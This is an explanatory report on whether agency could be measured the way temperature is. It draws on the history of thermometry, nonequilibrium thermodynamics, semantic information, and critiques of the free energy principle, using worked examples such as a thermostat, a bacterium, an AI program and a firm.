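# Can Agency Be Measured Like a Physical Quantity?

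## What agency is, and what made temperature measurable

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Biologists ascribe it to cells, economists to firms, computer scientists to programs, and nearly everyone ascribes it to people. It seems to come in degrees. A person appears to have more of it than a bacterium, and a bacterium more than a stone, but everyday language has no unit for the difference. Hotness once lacked a unit too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Aristotle classed hotness with justice and paleness as qualities, which can be greater or less but not equal. By the end of the nineteenth century, hotness had a unit, a true zero and a place in the laws of physics. Whether agency could become measurable in the same way depends on what agency is and on what made temperature measurable.

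This report uses five examples throughout. A rock rolls down a hill. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 20 °C and off again when the room is warm enough. A bacterium climbs a sugar gradient by swimming straight for a while, then tumbling into a new direction, and tumbling less often while the sugar concentration is rising. An AI program works on a task someone has given it, such as finding and fixing a software bug. A firm hires, invests and sets prices to make a profit.

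An onlooker could guess roughly where each of these will end up, but the reasoning would differ. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, illustrates the difference with a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws give the cannonball's whole path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but anyone predicting its path should assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground. The rock belongs with the cannonball, but it is less obvious where the other four belong.

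### A working definition

Many definitions of an agent use words such as "goal", "action" or "perceive", which need defining just as much. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to avoid these words and arrived at three conditions for agency.

They call the first one individuality, meaning that the system itself, not an observer, marks the boundary between it and its surroundings. A cell does this by building and repairing its own membrane. A gas in a container doesn't mark its own boundary, because only the container holds it together.

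Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. This condition turned out to be hard to pin down. Barandiaran and colleagues considered asking who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still seems to be acting. They considered statistical measures of influence, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it differ physically for only a split second. They settled on modulation. Write *a* for the agent's state and *e* for the environment's:

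da/dt = F_Q(a, e)  de/dt = G_Q(a, e)  Δp = H_T(a), with p in Q

In the left-hand pair of equations, the agent and the environment affect each other symmetrically under a set of conditions Q. The last equation breaks this symmetry because, over a time T, the agent changes a few of those conditions, p, in a way that the environment typically does not. For example, the diver's leg muscles change the conditions from solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

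Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, which it can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find food, and this counts as a failure because the bacterium's own organisation breaks down without food. Planets, by contrast, cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, as Barandiaran and colleagues point out.

An agent has to meet all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but no norm governs the tremors. A kitten warmed by its mother satisfies a norm for body temperature, but the mother does the warming. The bacterium swimming up its gradient meets all three conditions.

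Barandiaran and colleagues assess only the bacterium among the five cases, but their criteria settle most of the others. The rock fails because the slope and gravity drive it and nothing would count as its rolling badly. The thermostat regulates temperature, but it also fails, because someone else chose its set point and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. The AI program fails because Barandiaran and colleagues do not accept optimising an externally fixed function as a model of agency. Ball similarly grants a programmed robot only a "pseudo-agency", because its designer supplied the goal. The firm remains undecided because Barandiaran and colleagues list collective agency among the problems they have not addressed, although they allow that self-sustaining organisation need not be biological and might consist of habits or social processes.

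Whether the AI program counts as an agent depends on where its goal came from, which is a separate question from how well it pursues that goal. Someone who has to predict the program's next move may care only about the pursuit. The narrower term "goal-directedness" refers to the part of agency that concerns pursuing a goal. A thermostat or a program can be goal-directed to some degree without meeting the rest of the definition of agency.

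A bigger gap for measurement is that the three conditions sort systems into agents and non-agents but do not measure how much agency a system has. Barandiaran and colleagues do grant that norms can be stronger or weaker. They also concede that a modeller has some choice about what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, which touches on a wider dispute over whether agency is relative to an observer.

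### Entropy, information, utility and scales

Proposals for measuring agency use a fairly small set of mathematical tools. One is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log p, in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. If a bacterium is equally likely to swim on or to tumble, the entropy of its next move is 1 bit. If it swims on nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If it always swims on, its next move is certain and the entropy is zero.

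Mutual information is the number of bits we learn about one variable by observing another. It equals the entropy of the first variable minus the entropy that remains once we know the second. Suppose a room is too cold half the time. If the thermostat's heater is on whenever the room is too cold and off whenever it is not, observing the heater gives us 1 bit about the room. If the heater is in the wrong state one time in ten, 0.47 bits of entropy remain, so observing it gives us 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the heater switches at random, observing it gives us no information about the room.

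A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how far it meets a goal. A firm might assign 0 to bankruptcy, 10 to holding steady and 14 to rapid growth. If it is offered an even gamble between bankruptcy and growth, it compares the gamble's average, 7, with the 10 for holding steady, and declines. If we double every number and add 5, the gamble averages 19, holding steady is worth 25, and the firm still declines. Both sets of numbers lead to the same choice in every gamble, so the firm's behavior can't show which set is right, and it makes no sense to say that growth is worth 1.4 times as much as holding steady.

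That is a point about scale type, meaning which comparisons a measure's numbers support. The usual classification, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are meaningful as well. On a ratio scale, such as Kelvin, ratios are also meaningful because the zero is not arbitrary. Water at 60 °C is about 1.1 times as hot as water at 30 °C, not twice as hot, because the two temperatures are about 333 and 303 kelvins. The firm's utilities are on an interval scale. The claim "this program has twice the agency of that one" needs a ratio scale, so anyone who makes it has to explain what zero agency is.

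Quantities also differ in whether they double when a system is doubled. Two litres of water at 300 K have twice the energy of one litre at 300 K, but the same temperature. Energy is therefore called an extensive quantity and temperature an intensive one. It is not clear in advance which kind of quantity agency would be. Two identical firms side by side might have twice the agency of one, the same agency, or, if they get in each other's way, less.

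### How hotness got its numbers

The first instruments for hotness, called thermoscopes, could only show which of two things was warmer, by how far the liquid in a tube moved up or down. Marks on the tube turned this movement into numbers, but each maker used their own scale. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman kept his own standards without reference to anyone else's, as quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes.

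The notes follow a 2004 book of the same title by the philosopher Hasok Chang, who asks how anyone could check a thermometer before there were accurate thermometers to compare it with. Part of the answer was fixed points, phenomena that always happen at the same temperature. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, retells Chang's account of boiling water. In 1776, when even the best thermometers disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils, the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Steam at a standard pressure eventually provided a reliable fixed point, given a suitable vessel and a thermometer held clear of the liquid. Chang calls such fixed points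 "manufactured" because people had to learn the conditions that would keep the temperature of the phenomenon constant.

Two fixed points set the ends of a temperature scale, but they don't determine which thermometer is correct in between. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's figures for three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in steam. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

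Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We cannot directly observe the quantity we want to know, X (here temperature), so we infer it from one we can observe, Y (the height of a liquid). This requires a law, X = f(Y). But to test that law we would already have to know the values of X, which we were trying to find out.

De Luc thought he could avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points. He reasoned that the mixture's true temperature must be halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale, where water froze at 0 and boiled at 80. In the mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree. John Dalton denied this in 1808, and testing it requires a thermometer one already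 trusts, so De Luc's argument was still circular.

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set a weaker requirement, that thermometers of one kind should at least agree with each other, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one sort of glass read 360.5 °C and one made with another sort read 354 °C. Air thermometers he filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. This requirement, "comparability", relies on hardly any theory, only the assumption that a real property has a single value in a given situation. Chang regards that assumption as a principle that neither logic nor experience can justify.

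Comparability also has limits. It ruled out mercury thermometers at high temperatures but did not prove that air thermometers were right. A thermometer that Regnault filled with another gas had diverged from the air thermometer by almost three degrees by the time they reached 320 °C. Regnault was also somewhat lucky, because he might have found two kinds of thermometer that contradicted each other even though thermometers of the same kind agreed, or no consistent kind at all.

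Science got through this by what Chang calls epistemic iteration. Investigators start from unproven standards, use them to build better ones, and then correct the originals. One of his examples is the freezing point of mercury. Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury keeps shrinking regularly until it freezes. Claude Pouillet later measured the freezing point with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers, and their readings converged at around −40 °C. None of the instruments had been securely validated, but it would have been an odd coincidence for them all to be wrong by the same amount.

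### Equilibrium and the absolute scale

Two bodies in contact exchange heat until nothing further changes, a state physicists call thermal equilibrium. If A is in equilibrium with B, and B with C, then A and C will be in equilibrium when they meet. This is the zeroth law of thermodynamics, which *Brownian Thermometry Beyond Equilibrium* (Geiß and Kroy, 2019) treats as the conceptual basis of measuring temperature by contact. The law is not a truism, because many relations don't carry over in this way. For example, someone can get on with two people who dislike each other. Thermometers work because of this law, since a thermometer can serve as B and compare A and C even if they never touch.

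The zeroth law only sorts bodies into classes that share a temperature, and any set of labels for the classes would do. The second law of thermodynamics puts the classes in order, since heat flows by itself from hotter to colder. It also gives the order a scale, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined using an ideal heat engine. Such an engine draws heat Q₁ from a hot body and releases heat Q₂ to a cold one. The ratio Q₁/Q₂ is the same for every ideal engine working between the same two bodies, whatever substance it runs on. Kelvin's absolute scale in its final form sets T₁/T₂ equal to that ratio. An ideal engine working between 400 K and 300 K therefore turns 1 − 300/400, or a quarter, of the heat it draws into work, and no engine working between those temperatures can do better. The scale doesn't depend on a choice between mercury and alcohol, and only the size of the unit is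 left to choose. James Joule and Thomson did further experiments on real gases to connect this definition with real instruments. Today the kelvin is defined by the fixed value of a physical constant.

A still deeper definition is the one that Hecht, Caprini and colleagues (2024), in *How to define temperature in active systems?*, take as their starting point:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

Here E is a body's energy and S is its entropy, as defined above, for the distribution over the body's possible microscopic arrangements, in nats and multiplied by a constant. So 1/T is the entropy a body gains per unit of energy it receives, with its volume and number of particles held fixed. If one joule passes from a body at 400 K to a body at 300 K, the hot body loses 1/400 = 0.0025 units of entropy and the cold one gains 1/300 ≈ 0.0033, so total entropy rises. Total entropy tends to rise, so heat flows from the hot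 body to the cold one. The flow stops when ∂S/∂E is the same for both bodies, because moving energy in either direction would then no longer raise total entropy. Two bodies that each have the same ∂S/∂E as a third also have the same ∂S/∂E as each other, which implies the zeroth law. Temperature is intensive because doubling a body doubles both S and E, which leaves ∂S/∂E unchanged.

### Five tests

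The history of temperature suggests five questions to ask of any measure of agency. These questions are this report's own, not an established standard.

1. Is there a consistent "equal to" relation? If A has as much agency as B, and B as much as C, then A must have as much as C, within measurement error. Thermal contact supplied this for temperature. What could play the part of contact between a bacterium and a firm is far from obvious.
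2. Do the instruments agree? Measures that work on different principles should give the same value for the same system, or failing that should at least put systems in the same order.
3. Is the scale non-arbitrary? The spacing of the numbers, and ideally the zero, should come from the thing measured and not from whoever designed the score.
4. Is there a link to a deeper theory? The formula 1/T = ∂S/∂E explains why temperature behaves as it does. A measure of agency should connect in a similar way with something that scientists already understand.
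5. Does the quantity do work in laws? Temperature sets the direction of heat flow and a ceiling on every engine. A number for agency should predict something beyond itself.

The tests overlap with what Ohnesorge (2024), in *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, finds in successful cases of quantification: stable intervals under controlled conditions, agreement across instruments, and often the discovery of detail that nobody would have seen without the scale. He also describes a failure that seems uncomfortably relevant to agency. The Rossi–Forel scale graded earthquakes in ten levels, using signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". It was useful and recorded things that people in earthquake country cared about. But the signs did not rise and fall together, so one earthquake could get different grades at the same spot depending on which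 sign the observer consulted, and nothing justified treating the steps between levels as equal. A score for agency that pools persistence, foresight and self-maintenance could easily have the same problems.

No single test is decisive. Agreement between instruments is probably the easiest to overrate. The potter Josiah Wedgwood gauged furnace heat by the shrinkage of clay pieces. Chang argues that the critics who rejected this method had methods of their own that were just as poorly established, and that the "main strength was in their agreement with each other" (quoted in the NYU notes). Failing the tests doesn't show that there is nothing to measure either, since hotness would have failed most of them in 1693. The tests are also based on temperature alone, and other quantities became measurable in other ways. Length was easier to measure because rods can be laid end to end.

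### Where temperature gives out

The account so far assumes equilibrium, but temperature is still useful for many systems outside it. A room with a cold window is not at one temperature, but each small parcel of air is close enough to equilibrium to have its own, so physicists use a temperature that varies from place to place. For other systems, even this does not work. Geiß and Kroy describe an imaginary box that holds both matter and radiation, with one thermometer that responds to the matter and another to the radiation. At equilibrium the readings match, but out of equilibrium they may differ. Hatano and Jou, in *Measuring Nonequilibrium Temperature of Forced Oscillators*, found something similar in a model of a single driven oscillator, where the reading depended on how the thermometer interacted with the oscillator.

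Hecht and colleagues measured this disagreement by simulating 20,000 self-propelled particles, a common model of swimming microbes, and comparing definitions of temperature that are equivalent at equilibrium. The definitions still broadly agreed when the particles barely propelled themselves or were very heavy. For light, strongly propelled particles, they split into two groups. Temperatures based on the spread of velocities roughly agreed with one based on the forces between particles, while temperatures based on how far particles wander roughly agreed with one based on how they respond to a push. By the team's formulas, for the lightest particles simulated, self-propulsion adds over a thousand times as much to the temperature inferred from wandering as to the one inferred from velocity. Regnault's luck does not hold here, because each group is fairly consistent internally but contradicts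 the other.

Real bacteria cause the same difficulty. *Modeling the Efficiency and Effective Temperature of Bacterial Heat Engines* (Wiese, Kroy and Holubec, 2024) models an experiment in which a laser trap holds a microscopic bead in water full of swimming bacteria. The water never gets above 313 K, but the bacteria knock the bead about as if the water were much hotter. The water and the bacteria do not settle to a common temperature, so the zeroth law fails. The experimenters had reported that a tiny engine running on this bath exceeded a thermodynamic limit on efficiency. The paper traces the excess to a mismatch between two definitions of efficiency. With that corrected, the bead's "effective temperature" predicts the engine's performance in the ordinary way. A quantity can therefore fail the "equal to" test and still be useful in a law, at least for one probe in one set-up.

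It may even be a mistake to want a single number. In *Probing scale-dependent liveliness with nonequilibrium thermospectroscopy*, Mecke and Kroy (2026) simulated a long molecule that was more active in some places than in others, and held one bead of it in a trap of adjustable stiffness. A stiff trap picks up fast, local jostling, and a loose trap also picks up slow motions that reach the bead from further along the chain. As they loosened the trap, the effective temperature fell if the bead was in an active stretch and rose if it was in an inactive one. They treat the whole curve of effective temperature against trap stiffness as the measurement, because it shows at which scales the activity occurs. They propose using the method on living cells.

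Living agents are also far from equilibrium. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, a cell is a network of processes that keeps itself in that state and runs down if it stops. Temperature is therefore least well defined in the systems with the best claim to be agents, and physicists who define temperatures for economies face a similar problem. It would be unreasonable to demand that a measure of agency give one value for a bacterium under all conditions when temperature cannot do so for the fluid the bacterium swims in. It is fairer to ask for a range of systems and conditions in which the instruments agree, as thermometers do near equilibrium, and a way to tell when a system is outside that range.

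## Agency as a thermodynamic quantity

Temperature is hard to define far from equilibrium, but being far from equilibrium may be a clue to what agency is. A rock can last for a year without doing anything to preserve itself, whereas a bacterium falls apart unless it keeps finding and taking in energy. If agency is physical in the way heat is, we should be able to use the physics of energy, work and entropy to identify and measure this difference.

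### Work cycles

In a short piece for the website Edge, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman observed that physics has only "happenings" and no "doings", although a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient seems to be doing something. He asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf. He answered that it must be able to replicate and to perform a thermodynamic work cycle, though he said he wasn't sure.

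In a work cycle, an engine takes in energy, uses some of it to push something, and returns to its starting condition. A rock rolling down a hill does work on whatever it hits, but it doesn't complete a cycle because nothing carries it back to the top.

Kauffman was also interested in where the engine comes from. Energy does work only when something constrains its release. A cylinder, for example, confines steam so that it pushes a piston instead of spreading through the room. People have to make the cylinder. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), Kauffman held that a cell builds or alters the constraints on its own energy flows as it does work, and that these constraints then make further work possible. *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (2011) treats this feedback as a defining feature of Kauffman's agents.

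The feedback helps explain why a hurricane doesn't seem to be an agent, even though it is a heat engine running between warm ocean and cold air. A purely dissipative structure like this drains the gradient that sustains it as fast as possible. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) therefore calls such structures "self-eliminating" and contrasts them with agents, which act to preserve themselves.

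A bacterium meets Kauffman's requirements, but a rock and a thermostat do not. The requirements also seem to exclude a mule, which can act but cannot reproduce. Theorists who define life by self-maintenance avoid this problem by treating cell division as secondary, since a system must maintain itself before it can divide. Both requirements are also all-or-nothing, which is a bigger problem for measurement because a bacterium and a person pass equally. Measuring the work done per cycle wouldn't help, because a ship's diesel engine does far more work per cycle than either.

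### The entropy cost of a choice

Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, came closer to quantifying agency by asking where the information in a choice comes from. Someone who picks one of eight doors creates 3 bits of information, because nobody could have predicted the choice from the large-scale state of the world. The person is still a physical system that obeys the laws of nature.

Rovelli argues that agency appears when a description leaves out some of the physical links. A gas warms when compressed, and it responds in the same way whether a person pushes a piston or wind drives it down a mountainside. We treat the person or the wind as an agent when we ignore the causes of what they do. With people we have little alternative, because their internal workings are too complex to reconstruct. Many microscopic histories are compatible with the same large-scale past, and they can lead to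 different large-scale futures. A choice can therefore be open at the large scale even if every atom follows a strict law.

His model of a choice has very few parts. A hot body, the agent, occasionally touches a colder one, the world, which consists of N weakly connected pieces. At each contact an amount of heat Q usually passes from the agent, at temperature T_a, into one of the pieces, at temperature T_w. Beforehand all the pieces had the same average energy. Afterwards one of them is warmer for a while, and an observer can see which. The contact has selected one of N alternatives and so produced log₂ N bits of information. It has also raised the total entropy:

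ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/T_a

Rovelli argues that the entropy increase limits the information, so log₂ N must be less than ΔS when both are in bits. If the two temperatures are equal, ΔS is zero and there can be no choice. The model also explains why choices affect the future and not the past, since they depend on heat flowing from hot to cold.

This bound resembles Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, but it is much too loose to be useful in the same way. In the earlier example of one joule passing from 400 K to 300 K, total entropy rises by about 0.00083 joules per kelvin. That is nearly 10²⁰ bits, enough for an enormous number of choices between doors. Real choosers are so far from the limit that we can't use it to judge which of them is better.

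The model also lacks a goal, since the heat enters a piece at random and no piece would be the wrong one. In Rovelli's broadest sense, even a meteorite that strikes the Moon is an agent, if we are describing the Moon's surface and ignore where the meteorite came from. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, call this a "weak" characterisation and place their own between it and more demanding ones. Rovelli convincingly explains why choosing increases entropy, but steering towards a goal requires more than choosing.

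### Information that keeps a system in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose continued existence as a goal that any physical system could have. They ask how much of a system's information about its surroundings contributes to that goal, and call this part "semantic information". Mutual information alone doesn't measure this part because it counts every correlation, useful or not.

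In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's procedure, the investigator first chooses how to divide the world into a system and an environment, what time span to study, and how likely each starting state is. The investigator also chooses a measure of viability, meaning how well the system keeps itself in states where it continues to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy at the end of the time span. A living thing must stay within a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take, so if its entropy is high, meaning its state is spread over many possible arrangements, it is probably dead.

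The next step is to scramble the correlations. Imagine a large population of birds that have hidden food in forests and remember where. Now place each bird in a forest that a different bird stocked. The brains and the forests are all as they were, but the memories no longer match the hiding places. In symbols, the joint distribution p(x, y) of system and environment becomes p(x)p(y), which has zero mutual information. The investigator lets both versions of the world run for a year under the same laws and compares them. More of the scrambled birds starve. The resulting loss of viability is the "value of information":

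ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

Here S is the entropy of the system's final state. The same test gives a very low value for rocks, because swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any faster over a year. It also gives a low value for hurricanes, because a hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be in much the same condition an hour later. Being far from equilibrium is therefore not enough for a high score.

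As an invented example, suppose a cell has 1 living state and 1,024 equally likely dead states. Food is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the cell starts with 1 bit of information about which. It survives with probability 0.9 if it has this information and 0.5 if the information is scrambled. Its final entropy is the uncertainty about whether it is alive plus, if it is dead, 10 bits for which of the 1,024 dead states it is in. This is 0.47 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.47 bits, with the information and 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits without it. The information therefore raises the cell's viability by about 4.5 bits.

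The value of information is different from its amount. Suppose the cell also carries 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert separate these from the one bit that does by using partial scrambles, a form of coarse-graining that lumps some states of the environment together so that the system can no longer distinguish them. They look for the scramble that destroys the most information without changing viability, and the amount that remains is the amount of semantic information. Here that scramble removes the 1,000 bits and leaves 1 bit, which has a value of 4.5.

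Kolchinsky and Wolpert also ran the procedure on a simulated forager. Food lies in one of five positions in a row, and the forager starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the forager can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't need to know whether the food is in the second, third or fourth position. Lumping those three together leaves 1.37 bits, about 60% of the original information. The value of the information is much larger, about 22.1 bits.

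Both figures are in bits, which can be related to energy. At room temperature, acquiring one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, and the same work could instead have lowered the forager's entropy by one bit. The information therefore lowers the forager's entropy about 9.5 times as much as the minimum work needed to acquire it would have if used directly. Few other measures of agency have a comparable connection to established physics.

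Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that semantic information could measure agency, so that a system with more of it would be more of an agent. An investigator could find agents without deciding in advance where to look, by searching for the boundaries and time spans that maximise the measure. This is probably the strongest case anyone has made for agency as a thermodynamic quantity, because the measure applies to any physical system, is near zero for rocks, and has units that convert into joules.

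The first problem with this measure is whether to use the value of the information or the amount of semantic information. For a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, the value is negative. The amount is still positive, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert count every bit that affects survival, for better or worse. They leave open which would better identify agents.

The value of information also depends heavily on body size. In the invented example, every doubling of the number of dead states adds 0.4 bits. For an *E. coli* bacterium, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of its atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of around 2 to the power of 46 million. If information raised the cell's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, and dead cells had time to fall apart completely, its value would be around 18 million bits. For an animal with a billion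 times as many atoms, the same improvement in its odds would be worth roughly a billion times more. The value of information is therefore an extensive quantity, like energy, and in comparisons between species it would mostly reflect body weight. The amount of semantic information doesn't have this problem.

Neither number captures goals other than survival. A Pacific salmon uses a great deal of information to reach the stream where it will spawn and die, and scrambling that information might even prolong its life. Kauffman's requirement of reproduction would at least have covered this case. An AI program fixing a software bug needs information about the bug, but the program will usually still exist if it fails. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist, not the system, picks the viability function. They argue that almost any other goal requires the system to stay in existence. That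 is true, but many artificial systems continue to exist without having to use any information.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

Kolchinsky later joined a team that applied the method to something a little more like an animal. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that burns fuel as it moves across a plane at constant speed. It detects food within a distance R, turns towards it, and collects it once it is within a smaller distance r. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime. They scrambled its information by adding random error to the direction it sensed, and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 levels of error.

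At first the error made hardly any difference. A forager with a slightly wrong heading still passes close enough to the food to collect it. Past a certain point it begins to miss, and its lifetime drops sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold, and they derived a formula for the number of bits per detection at which it occurs:

threshold = log₂ π − log₂ arcsin(r/R)

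If the forager can reach half as far as it can sense, the threshold is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If it can reach only a tenth as far, the threshold is about 5 bits. The forager's speed and metabolic rate don't appear in the formula. The same threshold held for four search strategies, from straight lines to random walks.

The law's simplicity is encouraging, and experimenters had already begun to measure how much information real bacteria use. But the threshold is how much information a forager needs, which is an odd thing to equate with agency. Shortening a forager's reach raises its threshold, but nobody would say this makes it more of an agent. The threshold also depends on the surroundings. Where food is plentiful enough, the simulated forager is effectively immortal even if its sensor gives it no information.

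The model also exposes a problem with the original definition. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discard only information that can be lost without reducing viability. In this model every loss reduces viability, because a forager with a slightly wrong heading travels slightly further. Under a strict reading of the definition, all of the information is therefore meaningful, and for a perfect sensor the amount is infinite. The threshold is a sensible replacement, but using it means deciding that some losses are too small to count.

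### Work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, does without survival as the goal. Fagan's subject is intelligence, which he defines as a ratio:

χ = W / I

W is the goal-directed work that a system brings about, and I is the information it processes irreversibly, in nats. Processing is irreversible when it merges previously distinct states. For example, when a computer overwrites a memory cell, the cell no longer shows what it held before. Merging states releases a minimum amount of heat, so both W and I can be expressed in joules. Intelligence, the ratio of W to I, is then a kind of efficiency, like miles per gallon.

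To find W, Fagan compares what happens in the environment with what would have happened if the system had been passive. This excludes events that would have happened anyway, but counts large events that the system sets off with a small push, such as a single bit that triggers an automated process.

Suppose the thermostat overwrites one bit, or 0.69 nats, each time it switches on a 2-kilowatt heater, and the heater runs for ten minutes. The heater releases 1.2 million joules, so the thermostat scores about 1.7 million joules per nat. With a 4-kilowatt heater running for the same time, the score doubles, although the thermostat hasn't changed. A high score may only mean that a system controls a powerful device.

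Fagan introduces the goal through a "projection operator", a mathematical filter that keeps only the part of the work that serves the task. Someone has to specify that task, so Fagan writes of "externally specified goals". A heater's output counts in full if the task is to warm the room, but it counts for nothing, or against the heater, if the task is to save electricity. Fagan would also draw the system's boundary where it makes the system most efficient, so where an agent ends would depend partly on what we want it for.

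This is less of a drawback for an AI program than for a bacterium, because the program's task does come from someone else. In either case, though, the physics gives only the quantities of work and information, not which work counts as success.

### The free energy principle

The free energy principle is a more ambitious attempt to derive goals from physics. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it over about fifteen years. According to the principle, any system that persists behind the right sort of boundary will look as if it is forming beliefs about its surroundings and acting on those beliefs.

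The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, make a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) criticises the theory, but first explains that it divides the world into external, sensory, active and internal states. For a bacterium, these might be the sugar in the water, the receptors on the cell's surface, the flagella that propel it, and the chemistry that connects receptors to flagella. If we know the states of the receptors and flagella, learning about the sugar should tell us nothing more about the chemistry.

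The other main ingredient, variational free energy, scores a belief about something hidden. Write s for the hidden state, o for the observation, q(s) for the belief, and P for a model of how hidden states and observations go together. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) gives the formula, with E_q for the average under the belief:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

This rearranges into a more revealing form:

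F = −ln P(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

The first term is the "surprise", which is large when the observation is improbable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. This divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise.

Suppose that sugar is equally likely to be ahead of or behind a bacterium, and that a receptor signals "rising" 80% of the time if the sugar is ahead and 20% of the time if it is behind. The receptor now signals "rising". This signal had a probability of one half, so the surprise is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the bacterium's belief stays at 50–50, F is 0.92. If the belief shifts to 80–20 in favor of "ahead", as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 0.69, the lowest value any belief can give. A bacterium whose model makes sugar probable can also act to lower the surprise itself, by swimming to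 where there is sugar.

The argument that physical systems behave like this begins with persistence. A system that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of states despite random jolts. On balance, then, its dynamics must carry it from improbable states back to probable ones, which amounts to reducing surprise. If the system has a Markov blanket, the outside affects its inside only through the blanket. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. Someone who knew how these pair up could work out the external state from the internal one, so Friston treats the internal state as encoding a belief about the external one. The return to probable states then takes the form of a descent on variational free energy. The internal states seem to infer what is outside, and the active states seem to bring the world into line with expectations.

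If the argument worked, a system's own dynamics would determine its goals, which would be the states it tends to occupy. No scientist or user would have to supply them. The principle would still not make agency thermodynamic in the way its name suggests. As *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) notes, variational free energy is named for its similarity in form to thermodynamic free energy. It is a property of a belief and a model, and cannot be measured with a calorimeter.

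### Too broad or too narrow

One worry is that the principle applies to far too many things. A candle flame keeps its shape while wax vapour and air pass through it, and a pendulum with friction comes back to rest after every knock. If persisting behind a boundary were enough for inference, the flame would be inferring the draught and the pendulum would be inferring the hand that pushed it. The principle also provides no scale on which a bacterium would have more agency than a flame or a pendulum. Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits at a given moment, and a pendulum hanging in still air would presumably do well on that measure.

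Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, trace this kind of trouble to an ambiguity in the term "Markov blanket". In the original sense, which they call a "Pearl blanket" after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it is a feature of a statistical model. A modeller could find one in a model of a flame or a pendulum without learning anything about agency. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that moving from the first to the second requires strong theoretical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't provide. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that confusing the two is a danger, but see a continuum between them rather than a sharp split. Even on a continuum, someone would have to show that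 a given blanket is close to being a real boundary.

The mathematical critics have almost the opposite complaint, that hardly anything satisfies the principle's conditions. Aguilera and colleagues checked the derivation on very simple systems, whose variables affect one another weakly and linearly, with some random noise. They found that a loop of sensing and acting does not usually form a Markov blanket, because influences travel round the loop and leave correlations between inside and outside that the states in between don't screen off. The conditions held only where agent and environment affected each other symmetrically, which we don't expect of living things.

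Aguilera and colleagues also found that the principle predicts little about what a system will do. The free energy gradient describes an average over trajectories that share a blanket state, so it leaves out each system's history. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average points away from it. They compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, from which we can infer very little about what one animal will do next.

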